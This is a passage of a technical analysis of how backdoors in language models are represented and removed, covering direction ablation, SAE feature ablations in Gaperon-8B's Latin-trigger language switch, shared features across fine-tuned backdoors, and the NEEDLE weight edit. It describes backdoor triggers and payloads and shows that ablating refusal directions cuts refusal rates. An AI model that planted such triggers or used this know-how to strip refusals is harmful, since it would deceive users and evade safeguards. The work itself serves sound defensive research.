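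The projection cancels the sum of the three heads' outputs, but it removes only part of each one. The first head's output, (1,0,0,0), has a component of $1/\sqrt{3}$ along $r$. Removing that component leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0), which has two-thirds of the original squared length. The other two heads' outputs also keep two-thirds of their squared length. The three remainders add up to zero only because the heads contribute equally.

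On another prompt they may not. Suppose the first two heads respond more strongly and the third does not respond at all, so the trigger writes (1.5,1.5,0,0). The sum is again 3, and the projection again subtracts (1,1,1,0), which leaves

$$(1.5,\,1.5,\,0,\,0) - (1,\,1,\,1,\,0) = (0.5,\,0.5,\,-1,\,0)$$

The entries add up to zero, so the summing reader does not fire. A reader of the first entry alone still gets 0.5, a third of what it got before, and would fire if its threshold were 0.4. The third entry is now −1, although no head wrote anything there. A projection can therefore put values into the stream that the original computation did not produce, which is one way it could disrupt a later step.

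A nonlinear classifier can even detect the trigger on every prompt from the remainder. Suppose the trigger adds (1.5,1.5,0,0), (1.5,0,1.5,0) and (0,1.5,1.5,0) on three equally common kinds of prompt. The mean shift is still (1,1,1,0). The projection leaves (0.5,0.5,−1,0), (0.5,−1,0.5,0) and (−1,0.5,0.5,0). Their mean is zero, the same as without the trigger, so by the theorem in *LEACE*, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. But consider an MLP with one neuron for each of the first three entries, active when that entry exceeds 0.4. It would have two active neurons on every triggered prompt and none on ordinary ones.

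*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, makes the same general point that equal means do not prevent a non-linear predictor such as an MLP from recovering the concept. It adds that even a linear score can rank one class above the other more than half the time. In the example, the first entry is higher than its ordinary value of zero on two of the three kinds of triggered prompt.

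### Aligned writers and shared readers

The example separates two properties that the phrase "one shared direction" tends to run together. The heads may write along the same direction, or a later component may combine what they write along different ones. A reader here can be a neuron in an MLP, whose input weights form a vector $w$. It responds to $w^\top h$, and after the projection the trigger's effect on it is

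$$w^\top \Delta h - (w^\top r)(r^\top \Delta h)$$

If all the writers are aligned, each $\Delta c_k$ is a multiple of one vector $u$. The mean shift is then also a multiple of $u$, and as long as it is not zero, the projection removes the entire trigger effect on every prompt, however much its strength varies. So no later component, linear or not, can recover the trigger from that position. The convergence hypothesis describes this case.

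When the writers are unaligned and share one reader, their signals combine only at the reader. Disabling one of many heads again has a small effect, and projecting out $r$ still stops the reader on a typical prompt. On an unusual prompt, the expression above is guaranteed to be zero only if $w$ is parallel to $r$. The two were parallel in the worked example because the reader weighted the three heads equally and they contributed equally on average. Suppose instead that the mean shift is (2,1,0,0) and the reader still adds up the first three entries. On a prompt where the trigger writes (0,3,0,0), the projection leaves (−1.2,2.4,0,0). The reader's sum falls from 3 to 1.2, two-fifths of the original signal, which is below a threshold of 1.5 but above a threshold of 1.

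A third possibility is that several readers respond to different directions. Suppose three neurons each read one of the first three entries. Disabling the first head then silences one neuron. The payload still occurs if any one of the three neurons is enough to trigger it, but not if all three are required. Projecting out $r$ still silences all three neurons on a typical prompt because it removes the mean shift. On the prompt where the heads write (1.5,1.5,0,0), however, the first two neurons each receive 0.5 and may still fire.

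| Arrangement | Disabling one of many heads | Projecting out $r$, typical prompt | Projecting out $r$, unusual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned writers | Small loss | No trigger effect left | No trigger effect left |
| Unaligned writers, one shared reader | Small loss | Reader gets no signal | Reader may get some signal, and the remainder may still identify the trigger |
| Several readers of different directions | Anything from no loss to complete loss | Readers get no signal | Some readers may still fire |

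A low average ASR after direction ablation is compatible with every arrangement in the table. The prompts that still produce the payload are more informative, because the predicted results differ between arrangements only where the trigger's effect differs from its mean.

It would seem natural to test for aligned writers by projecting each head's output onto $r$. Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal in a small Qwen model. They found the eight heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction, and showed that a suffix designed to bypass refusal sharply reduces what those heads write along it. The measurement identifies which heads supply the component along $r$, but it says little about whether they are aligned. When $r$ is the difference-in-means direction, the projections of the mean changes must add up to the length of the mean shift:

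$$\sum_k r^\top \overline{\Delta c_k} = r^\top \delta = \lVert \delta \rVert$$

Some components must therefore have positive projections, whatever the geometry.

Cosine similarity with $r$ can also be misleading. If $n$ heads write equally long vectors in perpendicular directions, each vector has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their sum, or about 0.32 for ten heads. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.32 would look like strong alignment even though the heads share no direction. Comparing the heads' outputs with one another avoids this problem, because the cosine similarity between any two would be zero in this example and close to one if they were aligned.

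### Heads that write after the ablation

A projection at one layer removes only what earlier components have written. In the worked example, suppose the ablation comes after the first head but before the other two. It turns (1,0,0,0) into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0). The other heads then add (0,1,1,0), so the reader receives (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0), which sums to 2, and it still fires. This failure would not be evidence against a shared direction, because most of the signal had not yet reached the stream when the ablation was applied.

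Later layers can also write the removed component back. They read the edited stream, but *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that they add their outputs to the full one. To restore the trigger signal, they need some remaining evidence of the trigger, which could come from the part of the stream perpendicular to $r$. If the ablation covers only the last token position, the evidence could also come from other positions, where an attention head can still read the trigger tokens directly.

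Later components may also compensate for an ablation through self-repair, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found between whole attention layers. They can instead perform worse after an ablation, making the total loss larger than the ablated head's direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this downstream breakage. So if the payload survives an ablation at one layer, the direction may still matter, and if the payload disappears, part of the loss may come from later components performing worse.

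Ablating at every layer prevents $r$ from returning, but a later head could still write the trigger's effect along a different direction. Calculating a separate direction for each layer of the original model and removing them all at once is not enough either, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce. *LEACE* handles this by fitting and applying the edit for one layer, then running the edited activations through the next layer before fitting the next edit.

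### Setting the component to zero or to its ordinary mean

The worked example assumed that ordinary inputs have no component along $r$. In a real model they usually have one, and setting the component along $r$ to zero removes it too. Suppose ordinary text gives the activation (0.9, 0, 0, 0), where the first entry also serves some purpose unrelated to the trigger. The trigger adds (1, 1, 1, 0), so the triggered activation is (1.9, 1, 1, 0) and $r$ is the same as before. Projecting out $r$ turns both activations into (0.6, −0.3, −0.3, 0). They are now identical, consistent with the mean-shift argument, but they differ from the (0.9, 0, 0, 0) that later layers normally receive for ordinary text.

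The alternative is to set the component to its ordinary mean:

$$h' = h - r\,r^\top (h - \mu_o)$$

In the example, this adds (0.3,0.3,0.3,0) back, and both activations become (0.9,0,0,0). The trigger's effect is gone and the ordinary content is intact.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) compares two ways of suppressing refusal by changing the activation's component along one direction. One sets the component to zero, and the other sets it to its mean on harmless prompts, where the model does not refuse. The paper argues against treating zero as the value at which a behaviour is absent, because typical activations are often far from zero. In Hermes Eagle, a recurrent language model rather than a transformer, setting the component to zero produced strings of digits and word fragments, while setting it to the mean produced coherent text without refusals.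 Llama 2 did not collapse in this way, so the size of the problem evidently varies between models. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found the same weakness in transformers at the last layer, where activations share a large common component. Projecting that common component out of the direction cut the proportion of collapsed outputs in Gemma-2-9B from 50% to 1%.

The method of removal also affects how strongly a model seems to depend on what the researcher removed. *LEACE* compares two methods that both erase all linear information about parts of speech at every layer. In LLaMA-7B, erasing a random subspace of the same size left the prediction loss at 0.69 bits per byte. The LEACE edit, which preserves the overall mean, raised it to 1.73, while an older method that does not raised it to 3.24. The older method also ignores correlations between the entries of the vector, so we cannot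 attribute the whole difference to the mean.

Even the ordinary mean is right only on average. Ahmad and colleagues put every ablation on a common scale, where +1 is a component's intact value, −1 is its value on the matched opposite prompt and 0 is the midpoint. The same scale works for the component along $r$. Suppose one prompt has 6 units along $r$ with the trigger and 1 without it, and the ordinary mean is also 1. Setting the component to the mean gives exactly −1, and setting it to zero gives −1.4, slightly past the untriggered state. If another prompt has 6 units with the trigger and 5 without it, the mean gives −9 and zero gives −11, both far past the −1 that removing the trigger would give. The correct replacement for this prompt would be 5, its own value without the trigger.

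## Where the signal converges: one token position and the residual stream

By about layer 7 of Gaperon-8B, the early heads have written the trigger signal into the residual stream vector at the last position of the prompt. The test prompts end with the trigger, so this position holds the trigger's ninth and final token. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the whole mechanism runs through this one position from that layer on. If so, the outputs of many heads converge at one position, as the convergence hypothesis requires. The hypothesis also requires them to converge along one direction, and a shared position doesn't establish that, because the vector there has 4,096 dimensions.

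### Corrupting the last position at one layer

To test whether the last position is necessary, Kulumba and colleagues ran the model on the intact prompt and, at a single layer, replaced only the vector at the last position with the one from the corrupted run. With noise as the corruption, mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer, meaning the logit difference fell lower than in the corrupted run. They attribute this to the noise, which produces vectors that push the output away from French. When they used common English words instead of noise, mitigation was about 95%, but they tested this only at layers 5, 15 and 31.

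Near-complete mitigation is almost guaranteed in the first and last layers, so finding it at every layer is less impressive than it sounds. The model predicts the next token only from the final vector at the last position. Replacing that vector after the last layer therefore gives exactly the logits of the corrupted run, and mitigation is 100% by definition. The same would be true of any behaviour, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A few layers earlier, the result is still almost automatic, because only a few heads remain that could bring in information from other positions. In the first layers, corrupting the last position removes the end of the third Latin word, which is part of the trigger.

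The informative layers are in between, from about layer 8 to the low twenties. By then the early heads have finished assembling the signal, but the eight earlier trigger tokens still have their intact vectors, and many later heads could read them again. After a corruption at layer 15, sixteen layers of attention remain. If they could rebuild the signal from the earlier trigger tokens, French output would return, but it mostly did not when the corruption used English words. This single measurement is better evidence for a bottleneck than the results at layers 5 and 31.

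The test shows that later layers do not repair a corrupted vector at the last position, but it still doesn't rule out a second route. What a head reads from earlier positions depends on the vector at the current position, so corrupting the vector at the last position may stop later heads from attending to the trigger tokens at all. If only one direction were removed and the vector were otherwise normal, later layers might still pick up information about the trigger.

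Another experiment by Kulumba and colleagues suggests that attention to the trigger tokens still matters after layer 7, which seems to conflict with the signal being complete by then. They first blocked this attention only in the late layers, which had no effect, and then extended the block backwards one layer at a time. The signal weakened gradually until the block reached layer 17. The conflict may arise because the last position is itself a trigger position. Blocking attention to all nine trigger positions would also stop it from attending to its own vector, which might be enough to weaken the signal.

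From layer 28 onwards, corrupting all eight earlier trigger tokens had almost no effect, while also corrupting the ninth, at the last position, raised mitigation to about 108%. The effect of the ninth token is close to automatic, but the near-absence of an effect from the other eight is informative. The heads L30H0 and L30H2, which stood out in Lasnier and colleagues' search, evidently do not get their trigger information from the earlier trigger tokens at that stage. They probably pass on or amplify what the last position already contains.

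### One position is not one direction

Let $h_o$ be the vector at the last position without the trigger and $\Delta h$ the change that the trigger makes to it. A position bottleneck means that the output depends on the trigger only through $\Delta h$:

$$LD = F(h_o + \Delta h)$$

where $F$ stands for everything the later layers do with the vector. A direction bottleneck is a much stronger condition, because only the part of $\Delta h$ along one direction $r$ may matter:

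$$F(h_o + \Delta h) = F(h_o + r\,r^\top \Delta h)$$

The first condition doesn't imply the second. Suppose a hundred neurons in later layers each read a different direction of the vector, and each adds a little to the French logits. Replacing the whole vector would remove all of their contributions, so this model would pass every test that Kulumba and colleagues ran at the last position, even though no single direction carries the signal.

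A direction bottleneck can exist without a position bottleneck. If the trigger came early in a long prompt and every later token carried some of the signal along $r$, corrupting one position might change little, while removing $r$ everywhere would remove the whole signal. A weight edit like Kim and colleagues' acts at every position, so it could suppress such a backdoor too.

The two interventions also differ in how much other information they destroy. Replacing the vector at the last position deletes whatever the model has worked out there about the next word, in any language. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise, the model produced degenerate text in 6 of 10 cases, such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags. They warn that corrupting the last trigger position can produce nonsense with any method. Their experiments therefore locate the signal but don't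 show that it can be removed without damaging the model's output.

### What language probes detect in the middle layers

If the signal lay along one direction, the obvious candidate would be the one that separates French from English text. Kulumba and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. At each layer, they trained a probe on 30 pairs of French and English sentences and then applied it to triggered prompts. The probes confidently classified ordinary French as French at every layer. For triggered prompts, the estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and returned to about 1 only at the last layer.

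They interpret this as a signal that travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural language direction. A probe computes a score $s = w^\top h + b$ and converts it to a probability. Adding a signal orthogonal to $w$ doesn't change the score, so the probe would still classify the English prompt as English, which matches the result. But a signal with a modest component along $w$, too small to move the score past the boundary, would produce the same classification.

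Kulumba and colleagues also tried to measure the angle between the trigger signal and the natural French direction, but could not. They took the difference between the French and English vectors for each of 30 sentence pairs and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. The differences did so only at layers 0 to 5. At layers 16 to 29, where the trigger signal is least visible to the probes, the natural French direction is poorly defined, and they concede that it gives no stable axis to which the signal could be orthogonal. They nevertheless present the orthogonal encoding as a finding in the abstract, where "not detected by these probes" would be more accurate.

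There are two further reasons for caution. First, each probe had 60 training vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few vectors in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, whatever the labels. Many different probes would therefore have fitted the training sentences equally well, and they might disagree about the triggered prompts. Second, the training sentences confound the language of the context with the language of the continuation. A French sentence has a French context and will probably continue in French, whereas a triggered prompt has an English context and a French continuation. If the probes mainly detect the language of the context, "English" is the correct answer for a triggered prompt, and that answer reveals little about how the model represents its next output.

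The probes rule out the simplest version of a shared direction, in which the early heads push the vector straight towards ordinary French text and it stays there. There could still be a shared direction specific to the trigger. The difference between real and fake triggers would include that direction, but a researcher who derived $r$ from ordinary French and English sentences could easily miss it.

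### The last MLP and the French logits

The trigger signal becomes clearly French at layer 31. Restoring only that layer's MLP output in a corrupted run recovers about 62% of the logit difference, and using English words as the corruption gives a result within about 3 percentage points of that. This percentage is easier to interpret than those for earlier components because it measures a direct contribution to the logits. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow the last MLP, so almost nothing downstream can amplify or reduce its contribution.

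Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% to the 22% for the attention output of layer 17 and attribute the remaining 16% to distributed contributions and interactions. The sum is misleading because the 22% may already include some of the last MLP's effect.

The rest of the effect must come from what other components have already written into the stream. The median logit difference was −2.4 with English words as the corruption, compared with about 5.5 for the intact trigger. If the last MLP supplies 62% of this gap of 7.9, the other components supply about 3.0, which would raise the logit difference to about 0.6. This rough calculation uses medians and ignores the normalisation, but it suggests that the vector already points slightly towards French before the last MLP acts, and that the MLP then greatly strengthens this effect.

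The last MLP is the kind of later step that the disruption hypothesis refers to, and an ablation at every layer would also delete whatever this MLP writes along $r$. Kulumba and colleagues believe that the MLP handles the trigger signal and ordinary French indiscriminately, which would make it a poor place to intervene. But they did not patch the last MLP on ordinary French prompts, which they used only as a geometric reference. Ablating $r$ only in the middle layers would better test whether the signal has one direction, because it would not remove anything from the last MLP's own output.

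### Splitting the vector into features

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, ran an ablation of this kind on Gaperon with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of learned feature directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j \geq 0$ is how strongly the feature is active on this input, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most of the $f_j$ are zero for any given token. The SAEs for the 8B model have 32,768 or 131,072 features, many more than the 4,096 dimensions of the activation, so a single feature can specialise in something as rare as a trigger.

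Antoun and colleagues first looked for features that detect the trigger. They checked whether each feature was active at the last trigger token in 5,000 triggered prompts, and whether it was also active in ordinary pretraining text or in translation requests, which help exclude features that merely reflect a switch of language. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that were on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers on which it was active). An F1 of 1 means the feature was active on every trigger and nowhere else in the comparison. The comparison did not include fake or shuffled triggers, so such a feature might also be active on other strange Latin phrases.

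They then tested whether these features control the language switch. To ablate a feature, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus that feature's term. This also discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so they compared the result with the full reconstruction. They counted a run only if the full reconstruction still produced the target language on at least half of the prompts. A language classifier labelled continuations of up to 64 tokens for 100 prompts. This measures the payload, whereas the logit difference covers only the next token.

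They trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The table gives the best results for layer 15, from SAEs trained on data with extra triggered examples. A drop of 0.79 means the share of continuations in French fell by 79 percentage points.

| SAE trained on | Best F1, both triggers | Largest drop in French | Largest drop in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
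| MLP output | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Residual stream | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Ablating a set of up to ten features in the residual stream cut the share of continuations in French from 0.82 to 0.03 and the share in German from 0.92 to zero. Removing only the best single feature accounted for 0.67 of the 0.79 drop for French and 0.90 of the 0.92 drop for German. Removing one learned direction is therefore almost as effective as removing the whole set for German, but about 15% of continuations would still be in French.

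This is the best evidence in Gaperon for something like a shared direction. The ablation applies at one layer, after the early heads have assembled the signal and long before the last MLP, so it can't work by deleting the French that the last MLP writes. The output also looks fairly normal afterwards. In the runs behind those figures, 89% of continuations were in English after the ablation for French, and 97% were after the ablation for German. In one example from the paper, the model continues a prompt about an educational innovator with a French sentence about education before the ablation and a fluent English one about a school afterwards. A language label is a weak test of quality, but incoherent characters would be unlikely to be labelled English so often.

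The effect depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. The SAEs in the table were trained on data enriched to contain about 1% triggered examples. With the ordinary training mixture, which contained about 0.02%, the largest drop at layer 15 was 0.38 for French and 0.02 for German. A different type of SAE, trained on the enriched data, had a feature with a perfect F1 for French, but ablating ten of its features lowered the share of French by at most 0.06. That design keeps 10 or 100 features active per token, so the signal may be spread over more than those ten.

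The enriched data may produce such effective features because an SAE learns by minimising its reconstruction error. A feature that is active only on trigger tokens will tend to point along the average of whatever the other features do not reconstruct on those tokens. Its direction would then resemble a difference in means, and by the mean-shift argument its success would not show that the early heads are aligned. This is an inference, since Antoun and colleagues did not compare the feature's direction with the mean shift or with the early heads' outputs.

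### Why attention and MLP features had so little effect

Antoun and colleagues usefully distinguish features that detect a trigger from features that control the response to it. Their comparison of attention, MLP and residual features is less informative because they made it at layer 15, where the French signal is already in the residual stream. A residual SAE at that layer covers the sum of everything layers 0 to 15 have written, while an attention SAE covers only what the layer's own heads add, and those heads may contribute almost nothing to the French signal.

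The patching results support this. Between layers 8 and 30, Kulumba and colleagues found no individual component that helps build the signal, except possibly attention in layer 17, whose role is unclear. If layer 15's attention output contributes little even as a whole, ablating a few features within it should do little. Those features can still have a perfect F1, because heads in layer 15 can read the trigger from the stream and write a trace of it that no later layer uses.

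The attention and MLP SAEs for the 8B model cover only layers 15 and 26, so the failure of their features is evidence about those layers and doesn't show that the residual stream is the only useful place to intervene. The patching results suggest that attention matters in layers 3 to 7 and the MLP matters in layer 31. Ablating attention or MLP features in those layers would show whether single features control the trigger there.

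### How much of the vector one feature represents

The strongest residual SAEs are labeled "$L_0 = 1$", where $L_0$ normally means the average number of features active per token. If only one feature were active at the last trigger token, the reconstruction would be $b + f_j d_j$, and ablating that feature would leave only the constant $b$. The experiment would then replace nearly the whole vector, much like corrupting the last position, and its success would provide little evidence about directions.

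The label probably means something else. Antoun and colleagues trained the SAEs with a software library called SAELens. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the corresponding setting for this type of SAE is the weight of a penalty. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives a loss of this kind, which apart from one small extra term is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \tanh\!\left(c\, f_j \lVert d_j \rVert\right)$$

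Each clearly active feature adds about 1 to the sum, so the sum is roughly the number of active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the method, treats the coefficient and $L_0$ as separate quantities and reports that changing the coefficient changes the resulting $L_0$. The other settings in Antoun and colleagues' appendix match the example in the SAELens documentation. The page for the released SAEs, ALMAnaCH's *Gaperon Scope*, also lists an "l0" of 1.0 among the training hyperparameters.

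The results also suggest that "$L_0$" here is the weight of the sparsity penalty rather than the number of active features. Reconstruction with residual SAEs labelled "$L_0 = 5$" removed the French switch completely, before any ablation, while reconstruction with those labelled "$L_0 = 1$" kept it on 82% to 89% of prompts. Five active features should reconstruct an activation better than one, but a penalty five times as heavy should make the reconstruction worse. In the main French run, two different features also had a recall of 1.0, so at least two were active at the last trigger token on practically every triggered prompt.

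Zeroing one feature therefore probably did not replace the whole vector, although this is an inference. Antoun and colleagues show the actual number of active features only as training curves, and they do not report how much of the vector's length the ablated feature accounts for. If that share is large, the ablation could still remove much more than the trigger signal. The model still writes coherent English after the ablation, but this is only partial reassurance because it can recover the topic and language from the intact tokens before the trigger.

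### Detection without control at layer 31

At layer 31, after the last MLP, only three features qualified as candidates. Removing all three did not reduce the share of French, which was 0.71 with the full reconstruction and 0.77 after the ablation. The best candidate had a recall of 95% but a precision of 19%. It mostly promotes common French function words, so it seems to be an ordinary French feature that the trigger also activates. Antoun and colleagues conclude that by this point the trigger signal has become ordinary French output.

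That is a reasonable interpretation, but a single direction does control the output at layer 31. Apart from the normalisation, the French-minus-English logit difference is linear in the final vector $h$, so it can be written as $v^\top h$ for some fixed vector $v$. Projecting out $v$ sets the difference to exactly zero for every input, with or without a trigger. The candidate features failed because the selection favoured features specific to the trigger, while the features that produce French words are active in all French text.

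Projecting out $v$ at the last layer could stop the payload by disruption, because it would remove the model's preference for French tokens over English ones and leave every earlier trace of the trigger in place. An ablation that works at layer 15 is much more informative than one that works at layer 31, for the same reason that corrupting the last position is more informative at layer 15.

### What the French and German triggers share

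In the 8B model, the same feature can detect both triggers. The strongest detector in the main residual SAE, feature 11807, has an F1 of 0.999 for both the French and German triggers. Antoun and colleagues found shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, but none in 10 layers of the 1B model.

A shared detector looks like convergence on a larger scale, with two triggers feeding one direction. But a feature that responds equally to both triggers can't indicate which language to produce, so some other part of the vector must. If removing the shared feature stops both switches, the evidence about which trigger was present may remain in the stream, as the disruption hypothesis predicts. Antoun and colleagues do not say whether 11807 was the best single feature in the ablations, and they did not test whether the trigger was still detectable after they removed that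 feature.

They also tried to induce the switch by adding a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger. In the main residual run, one candidate feature produced French on 89% of such prompts, but the same SAE failed to induce German. They suggest that the model has seen too little German for a single direction to produce it, but SAEs trained without any triggered text contained a residual feature at layer 15 that produced German on 93% of prompts. A single direction can evidently push the model into German, so the feature that detects the trigger is probably not the one that selects the language.

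Ablating the features of those trigger-free SAEs at layer 26 lowered the share of French from 0.75 to 0.39 and the share of German from 0.92 to 0.39. Because the SAEs were trained without the trigger, these are presumably features of ordinary text that the trigger also activates. By layer 26, part of the trigger's effect therefore seems to depend on ordinary features, although Kulumba and colleagues' probes still classify the vector there as English.

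### Shared features in other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for common features in a set of backdoors much more varied than Gaperon's language switches. Most of the backdoors were added by fine-tuning. The payloads include harmful answers, refusals, wrong sentiment labels, dangerous advice for users in one country and the fixed phrase "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".

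Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through the original model and the backdoored one, and used an SAE to find the ten features whose activity differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of three source backdoors. The researchers then tested these five on the source backdoors and on four others not used in the selection. To test a feature, they added a negative multiple of its direction on triggered prompts. Unlike projection, this steering can overshoot. The table shows how much three of the features reduced ASR, in per cent.

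| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (source) | 98 | 89 | 98 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" (source) | 100 | 97 | 8 |
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 44 |
| Country-specific advice | 14 | 81 | 79 |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Wrong sentiment, by weight editing | 22 | 5 | 42 |

The table supports the claim that different backdoors use overlapping features, but not that they all share a single direction, because every feature fails on at least one backdoor. The first row also fits poorly with the idea that each backdoor has one direction of its own, because three different features each nearly eliminate the harmful answers. Either the mechanism needs all three, or the three directions overlap, or steering strongly along any of them disrupts the harmful answer. Mahmoud and colleagues score this backdoor with a classifier for harmful content, which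 would also count incoherent text as a success for the defence.

Adding F25828 to prompts without a trigger made the model produce the "WATCHING" payload 98% of the time. Subtracting it reduced that payload by 97%, so this direction can both induce and suppress the payload. The addition result is more convincing, because damage to the model could also suppress a payload but would rarely produce a specific one. Few other combinations of feature and behavior work as well both ways. For instance, subtracting F25828 reduced the country-specific advice by 81%, but adding it never induced that advice.

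Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a mean-difference direction from one backdoor and applied it to the others. It reduced the refusal backdoor's ASR by 77% and the "WATCHING" backdoor's by 62%, but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. A direction that suppresses one backdoor may therefore not suppress another. The sentiment backdoor's own mean difference might well suppress it, and at least one direction does (F33881).

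They got stronger results by intervening during training. When they suppressed the directions of the shared features while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the poisoned data, the harmful-answer backdoor had an ASR of 3%, compared with 95% after normal fine-tuning, and the "WATCHING" backdoor did not form. In Gemma-3-4B, the same method lowered the ASR of the country-specific backdoor only from 32% to 29%. The successes suggest that fine-tuning tends to build backdoors from features the model already has. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, where training a model to ignore one backdoor can weaken others. Both results fit a small set of shared directions better than a separate mechanism for each trigger, but this explanation still involves more than one direction.

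## What removing a backdoor direction from the weights achieves

Ablating an SAE feature suppresses a backdoor only while someone intervenes on the activations. To make the repair permanent, Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the model's weights. It requires no further training, clean copy of the model or access to the poisoned data, but someone must first find the trigger by other means.

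### The edit, step by step

1. Take 100 ordinary prompts and make a triggered copy of each. Let the model answer all 200, and at every layer compute the mean activation over the response tokens for each group.
2. For each layer $\ell$, take the difference between the two means, remove its overlap with the ordinary mean and scale it to length one. This is the backdoor direction $b_\ell$.
3. Find four directions associated with refusing harmful requests. The first comes from the difference in means between refused and compliant responses. The other three capture the largest remaining variation among 100 pairs of such responses.
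4. At layer 12, edit the output matrices of the attention block and the MLP so that they can't write along $b_\ell$, but leave what they write along the four refusal directions unchanged.
5. Run the partly edited model, measure how far its refusal components have drifted from their original values, and adjust the layer's MLP output matrix to compensate. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each layer up to 34.

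Kim and colleagues protect refusal directions because a plain edit, which only removes $b_\ell$, makes the model answer more harmful requests. They protect four because one alone does not account for refusal. When they ablated the first direction at a middle layer of Gemma, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95.3% to 48.4%. Ablating all four lowered it to 18.0%, while it stayed between 56.3% and 81.3% when they removed equally large components along random directions.

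To protect the refusal directions, collect them as the columns of a matrix $R$ and split off the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Since $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, the edited matrix satisfies $b^\top W' = 0$, as in ordinary weight orthogonalisation. It also satisfies $R^\top W' = R^\top W$, because $u$ is perpendicular to every refusal direction. Changing the matrix's output only along $u$ is therefore enough to remove its entire component along $b$.

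### Results on twelve backdoors

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B with six backdoors each, combining three payloads with two triggers. The payloads are the insult "You are stupid!", a stock refusal, and a line of code that assigns a made-up secret key. The triggers are the word "BadMagic" and a line at the start of the prompt that gives the current year. The code payload should appear only if the triggered prompt also asks for code.

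NEEDLE lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 99.5% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. The table shows the percentage of the edited models' responses that matched the payload on 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without it.

| Payload and trigger | Gemma, triggered | Gemma, untriggered | Qwen, triggered | Qwen, untriggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
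| Insult, year | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal, year | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| Secret key, "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Secret key, year | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the insult, the edited models match the payload no more often with the trigger than without it. The keyword list includes "Negative", which is a correct answer to a prompt that asks for the sentiment of a sentence, so the few per cent of outputs that still match may include hardly any insults.

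The refusal backdoor survived on some prompts, mainly in Qwen. Kim and colleagues expected this backdoor to be the hardest to remove because it produces a refusal, and the direction that separates triggered from ordinary responses largely overlaps with the behaviour that NEEDLE protects. They did not report how the plain edit affects this backdoor, so it is unclear whether it survives because of that protection.

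The zeros for the secret key may overstate the suppression, because a response counts only if it contains the exact key string. A model that still inserted a key but got one character wrong would score zero. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* documents a similar problem with subtracting a backdoor vector, where reworded refusals counted as cures.

The edit changed the models little on ordinary prompts. Benchmark scores fell by 0.48% of their value in Gemma and 0.72% in Qwen. The KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities moved, was 0.03 nats per token in Gemma and 0.11 in Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for four fine-tuning defences. Those defences were also less reliable. The best of them in Gemma left an ASR of 5.00% and lowered the benchmark score by 14.8% of its value.

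The comparison with the defence that has the same knowledge as NEEDLE favours NEEDLE on the secret-key backdoor. That defence fine-tunes the model on 100 general instructions with the trigger inserted and normal answers as the target, and it left this backdoor with an ASR of 84% to 91.5%. But the backdoor needs a request for code, and the model had already learned to answer other triggered requests normally, so most of these examples trained behaviour it already had. NEEDLE calculated its direction for this backdoor from coding prompts. On the refusal backdoor, which the training examples did match, the same defence reached an ASR of 0.5% in both models and did better than NEEDLE, although it made the models answer many more harmful requests.

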